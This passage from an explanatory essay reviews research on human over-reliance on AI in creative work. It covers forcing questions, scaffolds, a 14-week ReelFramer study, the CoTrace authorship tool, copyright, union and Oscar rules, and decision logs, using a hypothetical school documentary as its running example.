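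| Ownership, out of 7 | 4.803 | 3.722 |
| Autonomy, out of 7 | 5.379 | 4.389 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants whose highlights went to the AI also spent longer reading, about 9.5 minutes compared with 6.5. Qin and colleagues suggest that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" instead of understanding the articles. Highlighting so much also made sense, because the AI couldn't use anything participants didn't highlight.

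The higher reliance score with the highlights seems to mainly reflect participants writing or revising less themselves, rather than accepting more AI text. Multiplying the average scores by the average lengths, which is only a rough method, gives about 365 unchanged AI words per essay with the full articles and 384 with the highlights. The remaining words, which participants wrote or revised themselves, fall from about 150 to 30.

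The score also doesn't measure over-reliance, because it rises whether the unchanged text is excellent or terrible, and the researchers neither rated the essays nor planted errors in them. The experiment gives little support to the idea that personalised help feels like one's own thinking. Participants didn't rate suggestions based on their highlights as significantly closer to their own ideas, and they felt less like the author. They seem to have kept the text even though they noticed it wasn't theirs.

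The school editor could have the same problem if they gave the AI all their viewing notes and asked for a sequence. Qin and colleagues recommend separating highlights made for understanding from those meant for the AI. The editor can take notes for their own use, then choose a few to give the AI.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations from the AI did. Explanations can even increase over-reliance, because people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. However, people in that research often found the most effective steps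 frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step in the plan, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the activity for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

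| Group | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted flawed AI work and as under-reliance when someone rejected sound AI work. This is a better measure than the share of AI text in an essay because it accounts for the quality of the output.

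The group asked the assumptions question had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which had the highest. No group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but the difference could also have arisen because the what-if question increased it.

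An appendix analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks adds to the doubt. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with no question, which contradicts the main result. It also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the flawed tasks look easier than the sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted results. The analysis most likely counted wrong answers as right ones, but the paper doesn't address the contradiction.

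The effects on trust and effort were small. People who answered the assumptions question were more likely than those with no question to change their rating of whether the work was ready, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment, and a changed rating isn't necessarily correct. Overall cognitive load didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants found answering both questions more helpful than answering either one, but answering both didn't significantly reduce over-reliance.

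The assumptions question is still worth trying because it takes little effort. If the AI proposes opening the school film with the parents' meeting, the editor can ask what assumptions that choice depends on. It might depend on viewers already knowing that the school is closing, an assumption the editor could easily miss after a month with the footage.

### Goals, steps and longer prompts

Other methods make people think before the AI produces anything. Kewenig and colleagues tested metacognitive scaffolds, which are prompts and controls that help people plan and monitor their own thinking. They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half used an interface that prompted them for their message, intended reader and goal, then offered choices about structure and what to consider. Everyone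 wrote the second brief with an ordinary chat window.

| Average result | Ordinary chat | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief, in minutes | 16.4 | 27.8 |
| Cognitive load during first brief, out of 10 | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Quality of prompts for second brief, out of 39 | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Remembered the topic of the first brief three days later | 46% | 65% |

An AI judge rated the scaffolded briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who scored about a fifth of the briefs, rated them 0.44 points higher. Both still found some advantage in the second brief, after the scaffold was removed. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people returned for the follow-up.

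People who used the scaffold produced better work but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. Specifying a goal gives someone more influence over the result, but filling in a panel can feel like following instructions from the software. The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted flawed output, so it is evidence that scaffolds improve requests and engagement, but not direct evidence that they reduce over-reliance.

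Writing longer prompts may help people feel more ownership of work they make with AI. In two experiments reported in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people wrote short stories themselves or gave an AI prompts of different lengths. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories. They often added plot details, so the stories contained more of their own material. The paper also describes a submit button that people had to hold down for longer when their prompt was short, which led them to write longer prompts.

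This restores only part of what AI writing takes away, and that part is a feeling. Someone could write a long prompt, feel proud of the story and still miss a serious flaw in it. The length of a prompt probably matters less than what the person decides in the extra words. The school editor gains little by adding "make it moving and beautifully paced" to a request, but adding "hold on the gate until the caretaker is out of sight" means the editor has decided when the shot ends.

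### Fourteen weeks with ReelFramer

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they don't show whether people learn to rely on AI more sensibly over time. Wang and colleagues followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned web articles into short news videos. Their tool, ReelFramer, used GPT-4 to suggest characters and write scripts in which the journalists acted out the news. An editor reviewed every video before publication.

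The journalists made 26 videos, 20 of them with ReelFramer. Between them, the videos had 34 problems that the editor wanted fixed:

| Problem | From the AI | Not from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Major (reshoot the whole video) | 11 | 4 |
| Minor (fix part of it) | 15 | 4 |

The most common major problem was a tone so positive that news sounded like advertising. The AI caused 76% of the problems, but the students had used it for 77% of the videos, so these numbers don't show that it was worse at writing scripts than they were. It is more worrying that the journalists had read, rehearsed and spoken these lines on camera without objecting. When the editor asked why, a typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK."

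The students also said they had edited about half of each AI script, so heavy editing, like a high acceptance rate, doesn't show how carefully someone examined the AI's work. Two professional journalists, whom the researchers followed for four weeks, did much the same as the students. Four of their six major problems and five of their eight minor ones came from the AI.

The students' reliance on the AI changed over time. Their five first videos contained 11 AI errors, and all five needed reshooting. Three students went on to make six videos each, and their last ones contained no AI errors. Wang and colleagues also report that the students increasingly added their own ideas, such as using a real dog in a story about crowded animal shelters and giving characters more personality through acting. After interviews with 42 viewers suggested that the videos needed more movement, one student opened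 a report on maple syrup by pouring some over waffles.

This is good evidence that heavy early reliance need not last, but progress was uneven, and one student's third, fourth and fifth videos all needed reshooting. The study also had no comparison group, so the students may have improved mainly because they were learning an unfamiliar format. They had an editor who criticised every video and a report on what viewers wanted. Someone working alone with an AI has neither, and might keep accepting the same faults for much longer.

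### Whether creative skill declines or grows

Wang and colleagues saw no loss of skill over the 14 weeks, but they didn't test the students' skills without the tool before and after the study. They acknowledge that a year-long study might have had a different result.

Studies outside the creative professions give some reason for concern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse and gave up more easily after losing access to an AI they had used for only 10 to 15 minutes, particularly if they had used it for direct answers. In a four-month essay-writing study that Mikeda describes, people who had relied on AI couldn't match the control group after the researchers took it away.

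*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, includes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 before their clinics introduced it and 648 afterwards. Kewenig and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that doctors got worse at detecting growths without AI. But the study was observational, so other changes in the clinics could explain the result, and detecting growths isn't creative work.

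People can also learn from AI. In an experiment described by Kewenig and colleagues, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-generated examples. They put in less effort while practising, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Similarly, a film editor might learn a new way to structure a scene by studying an AI's version and then cutting the next scene alone.

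The longest studies of artists cover attitudes and working habits but don't measure skill. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) reports five years of interviews with Chinese digital painters, in which 13 of the original 17 took part every year. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), another long-term study of Chinese painters, found that they were sceptical of AI at first, then used it to meet deadlines, and later treated it as a collaborator. They welcomed help with ideas but resisted tools that would take over the process. These painters didn't simply hand over more work each year, but people who volunteer for years of interviews about their art may be unusually reflective.

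*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes long-term creative decline mainly through theoretical models and arguments about lost practice. No study described here tested how well artists, writers or film editors worked without AI over several years, so the long-term effect on creative skill remains unknown. A film editor worried about losing skill could cut one scene in each project without AI and ask the same colleague to compare these scenes from year to year.

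### A test with planted suggestions

The school editor can test for over-reliance directly with help from a colleague:

1. Before seeing the AI's suggestions for a scene, the editor writes down which clips they would use and why.
2. The colleague chooses 20 good AI suggestions and mixes in ten deliberately poor ones, keeping a private list of their timecodes.
3. The editor accepts or rejects all 30 in the usual way, giving a short reason for any change to the written choice.
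4. They compare the acceptance rates for good and poor suggestions, then remove every planted clip from the project.

The written choice makes anchoring visible. If the editor drops their own choice in 12 scenes but can explain only three of the changes, the AI is probably making the creative decisions. Recording choices first may also have a longer-term benefit. In one experiment that Kewenig and colleagues cite, students who had to produce ideas before consulting AI did no better immediately, but they gained the most on a later task without AI.

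The poor suggestions need to be plausible. One might cut a mother's sentence before the word "but", so that she seems to welcome the closure. Another might use the caretaker's remark about the broken boiler as if it were about the closure. A dull clip is a bad choice because the editor might have a good reason to like it. Afterwards, the editor should watch all ten in context. If they would still keep one knowing what it was, accepting it wasn't over-reliance and shouldn't count.

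These invented results show why the two rates need to be separate:

| Pattern | Good suggestions accepted | Poor suggestions accepted | All suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant | 18 of 20 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Selective | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Under-reliant | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

Accepting seven of the ten poor clips suggests over-reliance, because the editor barely distinguishes them from the good ones. An editor who accepts 18 good clips and only one poor one shows no such problem, even though they accept most of what the AI offers. The under-reliant editor rejects nearly all the poor clips but also rejects 14 good ones.

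Ten poor suggestions are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If the editor accepts seven of the ten, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate is about 40% to 89%. If the editor accepts one, it is about 2% to 40%. The test may also make the editor seem more careful than usual, because an editor who knows that some suggestions are bad will probably look harder. It would be more realistic if the editor agreed to the test without knowing which week it would happen, and the colleague planted a few poor suggestions at a time during that week.

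### How much friction is worthwhile

All these methods deliberately add friction, or extra effort. In the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, the scaffold added more than 11 minutes to a task that otherwise took about 16. People may also avoid effort even when they know it could benefit them. Although the best briefs could earn a bonus, 40% of participants copied much of the task text into their prompts for the second brief instead of working out what to ask for.

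The school editor therefore needs to choose which of the AI's choices to question. The viewing notes narrowed its markers to about 1,100. Suppose it takes 30 seconds, an invented figure, to ask what the AI had assumed for each one. Questioning them all would take more than nine hours, but questioning the 30 choices that matter most to the story would take only 15 minutes, including the opening, the ending and any quotation that could damage someone's reputation. The planted test might take the editor half an hour and the colleague an hour, and it would show whether the extra questions are necessary.

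An editor who accepts one poor suggestion in ten can keep the questions for those 30 choices and work quickly through the rest. One who accepts seven should cut their own versions of important scenes before using the suggestions, then repeat the test with new clips. Scheduling the second test from the start would be sensible, because an editor who is behind in week three is more likely to over-rely on the AI and to skip the test.

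## Checking afterwards who made the creative decisions

When the school film is finished, a broadcaster, an awards body or a copyright office may want to know how much of it is the editor's work. Counting the clips the AI suggested can mislead them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI suggested 60 of the film's 90 clips. By that count, the AI made two-thirds of the selection, but the editor may have decided to follow the caretaker, specified what each scene had to show, and used the AI only to find suitable shots. Another editor could place all 90 clips by hand while following an outline that the AI wrote, and would get all the credit by the same count.

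Counting words has the same problem. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two students. One types every word of an essay, but an AI proposed its central argument and restructured its main paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred messages and uses the AI only to write the text. A word count would credit the first student with all of their essay and the second with none of theirs.

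### Measuring who shaped the goals

Kim and colleagues built a tool called CoTrace that analyses the conversation instead of the finished work. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. For the school film, the outcome might be "an opening sequence", and the requirements might be "starts with the last school dinner", "has no narration" and "lasts less than 90 seconds". CoTrace uses AI models to work through four steps:

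1. It identifies the outcomes and splits each message into actions, such as proposing an idea or producing a draft.
2. It lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether earlier actions influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. It adds up the influence scores for the person and the AI, keeping the shaping of goals separate from carrying them out.

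The third step deals with ideas that the AI prompted but the person put into words. Suppose the AI's outline mentions the school dinner, and the editor then asks for an opening set there. If the editor's direct influence scores 1 and the AI's indirect influence scores 0.5 (both invented numbers), the editor's share of that requirement is 1 / 1.5 = 67% and the AI's is 33%.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75% to 89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, while the models did 96% to 99% of the execution. The models rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to specific requirements. They often influenced users indirectly, through drafts that made users think of something to add or change.

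Vague requests gave the AI more influence. In simulations where one AI played the user and another the assistant, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated user could leave requests vague. An editor who asks for "something warmer" is probably leaving more of the decision to the AI than one who asks for the children's voices to start before the picture.

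CoTrace may miss decisions that nobody states. In real academic writing sessions, chat-based models introduced 33% of the requirements, compared with 5% for autonomous agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents took less initiative in shaping goals. But an agent can choose 12 clips without stating any rule for choosing them, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the agent decided little.

Ten people also used CoTrace to examine their own travel-planning conversations. Nine said it helped them notice something new about the collaboration. One participant said they agreed with the final outputs but hadn't necessarily made "the micro decisions".

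After using the tool, participants rated their own share of the execution an average of 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how much the AI had shaped their goals changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, for a net drop of 0.4. The tool changed people's minds about the AI's influence on their goals without generally persuading them that it had been greater. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen may have swayed participants, and the study had no independent measure of whether the new ratings were more accurate.

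In manual checks, CoTrace's labels were more than 90% accurate, but the researchers describe its contribution scores as estimates, not measures of responsibility or quality. The tool also needs the full conversation, so it can't analyse a finished film whose makers kept no records.

### What copyright law tests

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) explains when people can claim copyright in work made with AI. *First Look*, an article in the Hollywood trade publication The Ankler, reproduces a document that quotes the report's main conclusions. Copyright depends on whether a person had enough control over the work's expressive elements, such as its particular words or images. Prompts alone don't provide that control with current, generally available technology. Copyright may protect a person's own material that remains perceptible in the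 AI's output, as well as a person's original changes to AI material or original selection and arrangement of it. Whether it applies depends on the individual case, and it covers only the human contributions.

The courts have only partly settled who can claim copyright in work made with AI. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling against AI authorship (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) points to *Allen v. Perlmutter* for guidance on how far a person can claim copyright in a work they generated with AI.

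Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to create an image with the AI tool Midjourney. According to the legal website Mondaq, he argues that this was original enough for copyright and compares AI to a camera. The US Copyright Office opposed him in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January. According to The Fashion Law, the Office holds that refining or curating AI output isn't enough unless applicants limit their claim to their own contributions. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided on 7 July.

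People shot the school footage, so using AI to search it shouldn't affect the copyright in the pictures. Copyright in the selection and arrangement of the clips is more doubtful. If the editor released an AI's rough cut unchanged, the editor's claim to have selected and arranged the clips would probably be weak. A dated story plan and saved versions of the project would make the claim easier to support.

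### Union and award rules

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, has a contract with the studios that runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Members approved it on 24 April, as Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, updated on 13 November 2026, sets out the AI terms:

- AI isn't a writer, so the text it produces can't count as "literary material" under the contract.
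- Companies must tell writers if material they provide contains AI-generated text.
- Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to use it.
- A writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated script to rework counts as its first writer.

These terms date from 2023. According to the WGA summary, the main addition in 2026 is that companies must notify the union if they license writers' work to train commercial generative AI.

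The contract's rules depend on who wrote the text and how a company obtained it, because their purpose is to protect pay and credit. The last term in the list prevents a studio from generating a script and paying a person only for a rewrite. But that person would count as the first writer even if most of the plot came from the AI, so the credit wouldn't show who decided what happens in the story.

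The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences comes closer to testing creative control. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), announced on 1 May, covers feature films released in 2026. Screenplays must be "human-authored", and acting roles are eligible only if people demonstrably performed them and consented. The Academy may also ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and about its human authorship.

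The rules still state that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, as Euronews (2026) reports. Each branch of the Academy must consider how far a person was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Voters make this judgement, and the Academy's announcement doesn't set a threshold or specify what evidence a filmmaker should keep.

These tests would treat Kim and colleagues' two students differently if they were screenwriters:

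| Test | AI supplies the plan, person writes every word | Person directs every choice, AI writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | All the person's work | All the AI's work |
| CoTrace | AI did much of the goal-shaping | Person did nearly all the goal-shaping |
| US copyright | Probably protects the person's wording | Probably doesn't protect text that comes from prompts alone |
| Writers' contract | Person's text can count as literary material | AI's text can't count |
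| Oscar screenplay rule | Depends how the Academy interprets "human-authored" | Also depends on the interpretation |

Copyright and the writers' contract therefore favour the person who made fewer of the story decisions. There are good reasons for both to focus on the text, but passing either test is weak evidence that someone had creative control.

### The framework from Kathleen Kennedy's group

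In August 2026, a group of filmmakers and technologists proposed classifying AI use by how much control people keep. The group had met privately since November 2023, in meetings organised by Kathleen Kennedy, a producer of *Jurassic Park* and former president of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute. About 120 people attended a larger event shortly before the group published its proposal.

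The full list of participants is secret, but The Ankler names some of them, including Jon Avnet, who co-chairs the AI committee of the directors' union; Bryn Mooser, whose production company has explored the uses of AI; and Mira Lane, a Google vice-president. The Ankler's reporter and editor-in-chief also attended the meetings, so its account isn't independent.

The group's document, *Human Generative Workflows*, divides AI use in final footage into three categories:

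- **Utility techniques** solve problems that generally have a correct answer, such as removing noise from a recording.
- **Human generative workflows** use generative models under an artist's detailed control, often with models trained on the artist's own work.
- **Machine generative** material comes from prompts, with the system determining the details and replacing human creative work.

The main example of the middle category is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by a team of about 45 people. They painted concept art, trained small models on it, and gave the models rough animation to follow. When the results were wrong, the team painted over them and retrained the models. The document argues that people authored every frame, even though AI generated them.

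The group wants productions to use these categories internally, in credits and in documents for the unions. It proposes asking where in the process a film used AI, who used it and with how much control. The answers would be more informative than a credit like the one on *Heretic* (2024), which states that its makers used no generative AI.

The website Magpie calls the proposal's approach sensible but doubts that filmmakers will be the ones to decide the matter. The proposal also sets aside training data, consent, licensing and the effect on jobs, which are some of the main reasons people object to AI in film. Google has an interest in the proposal because its researchers worked on the film used as the main example.

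The categories also imply more legal certainty than the law provides. The document labels human generative workflows "copyrightable", although the Copyright Office conclusions it quotes require case-by-case judgement.

A bigger problem for a documentary editor is that the categories barely cover selection. An AI that picks 12 clips of the caretaker generates no footage, but it also isn't solving a technical problem with one correct answer. The document says the same logic applies to editing but doesn't work out an example. It also concentrates on material in the final film, whereas an AI may influence the school film most through an early outline that viewers never see.

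Buyers' requirements are less settled than the published rules. The document reports that sales companies and rights advocates are beginning to push for certification standards. Amazon says that filmmakers drive the creative choices at its AI Studios, but that statement doesn't specify which records filmmakers must supply. Some AI studios already have their artists record the tools and prompts behind each shot. Before work starts, the school editor should ask the broadcaster and any insurer what records they need, since prompts can be impossible to recover months later.

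### Railbound

*Railbound*, a short film by the creative director Alex Naghavi, shows how AI could generate movement without deciding the story. Naghavi used AI to animate Mike Brodie's documentary photographs of people travelling on trains. Starling Lab's *After the Rubicon* (2026) reports that Naghavi worked closely with Brodie and that the film discloses its mixture of photography and AI from the opening credits. It also reports that people made every narrative and emotional decision, including those about pacing, sound and performance.

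The film's awards entry, published by The One Club, describes over 180 shots that the makers revised repeatedly to preserve the light, grain and expressions of the photographs. They rebuilt any animation that drew attention to itself. A conversation between a father and daughter connects pictures taken years apart.

This is the makers' own account, and Starling Lab's description seems to rely on it. People plausibly chose the conversation and the order of the photographs. It is harder to tell who decided how a face moved, because an AI that animates a photograph has to invent the movement. The makers could reject a movement they disliked, but the account doesn't show how often they kept the first one they saw. That matters in a documentary even when the makers control the story, because a small smile can change what viewers believe about a real person.

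### A decision log for the school film

The school editor can keep better evidence by recording important decisions as they happen. These three rows are invented:

| Decision | Options seen | Who proposed it | Who chose | Reason | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End on the locked gate | Gate, children waving, empty classroom | Editor, before seeing an AI outline | Editor | "Leaves open what the caretaker knew. The waving tells viewers how to feel." | Yes, both other endings saved |
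| Open with the last school dinner | Dinner, school bus arriving | AI | Editor | "The empty seats show how few children are left before anyone mentions closure." | Yes, bus opening saved |
| Leave out the mother who supported the closure | Only the AI's sequence, which omitted her | AI | Editor | "Flows well." | Yes, but no other version exists |

The editor chose in all three rows, so that column alone would suggest that the editor had complete control. The second and third decisions both came from the AI, but only the third looks like approval without judgement. The editor saw only one option for it, and the reason given, "Flows well", could describe almost any sequence. The reason doesn't mention the mother, so the editor may not have noticed that she was missing.

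In the second row, by contrast, the editor compared the dinner with another opening and gave a reason based on what is in the footage. If the editor had thought of the dinner after reading an AI outline, the entry should include that, because "Editor" alone would leave out the indirect influence that CoTrace tries to measure.

Omissions are easy to leave out of a log because nothing on the timeline prompts an entry. Before the last pass, the editor can compare the film with the viewing notes and add a row to the log for every important person or event that is missing. Here, the editor would notice that the mother's interview is missing, watch it again and build a version that includes her. The editor might still leave her out, but would then have a reason to record. That reason should come from the footage or the story, because "This is my ending" expresses psychological ownership rather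 than control.

### The case against keeping a log

An editor who logs every decision will have less time to edit. If each row takes two minutes (another invented figure), logging only the 30 choices that the editor already questions closely would take an hour over the four weeks, but logging a decision on each of the 1,100 markers would take almost 37 hours.

A more serious objection is that people can write logs to please whoever will read them. An editor applying for copyright has a reason to describe every decision as their own, and an AI could produce 30 thoughtful explanations in seconds. Writing each entry on the day of the decision helps but doesn't prevent this.

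A consistent set of files is harder to invent than a written reason. The editor can link each row of the record to saved versions of the rejected options, and a colleague can ask to see the files for three rows picked at random. The editing program may also record when a suggestion arrived and when the editor accepted it. If the editor accepted a four-minute sequence after 20 seconds, they can't have watched it properly first, whatever reason they gave.

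People can disagree even when the records are honest. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and assess two students' conversations with an AI, first without CoTrace and then with it. Both assistants found broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 for the assignment and the other kept the original mark of 100. A broadcaster and an editor could likewise agree that the AI proposed the opening but disagree about whether that matters.

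A log also can't show whether the editor would have noticed a bad suggestion. The test with planted suggestions checks that. No experiment described here has tested whether keeping a log improves decisions. A log is most likely to help if the editor keeps it mainly for their own use and extracts what other people need later. Few people would write "Accepted because it was late" in a log meant for an awards committee, but the entry is useful because it shows the editor which scene to watch again in the morning.
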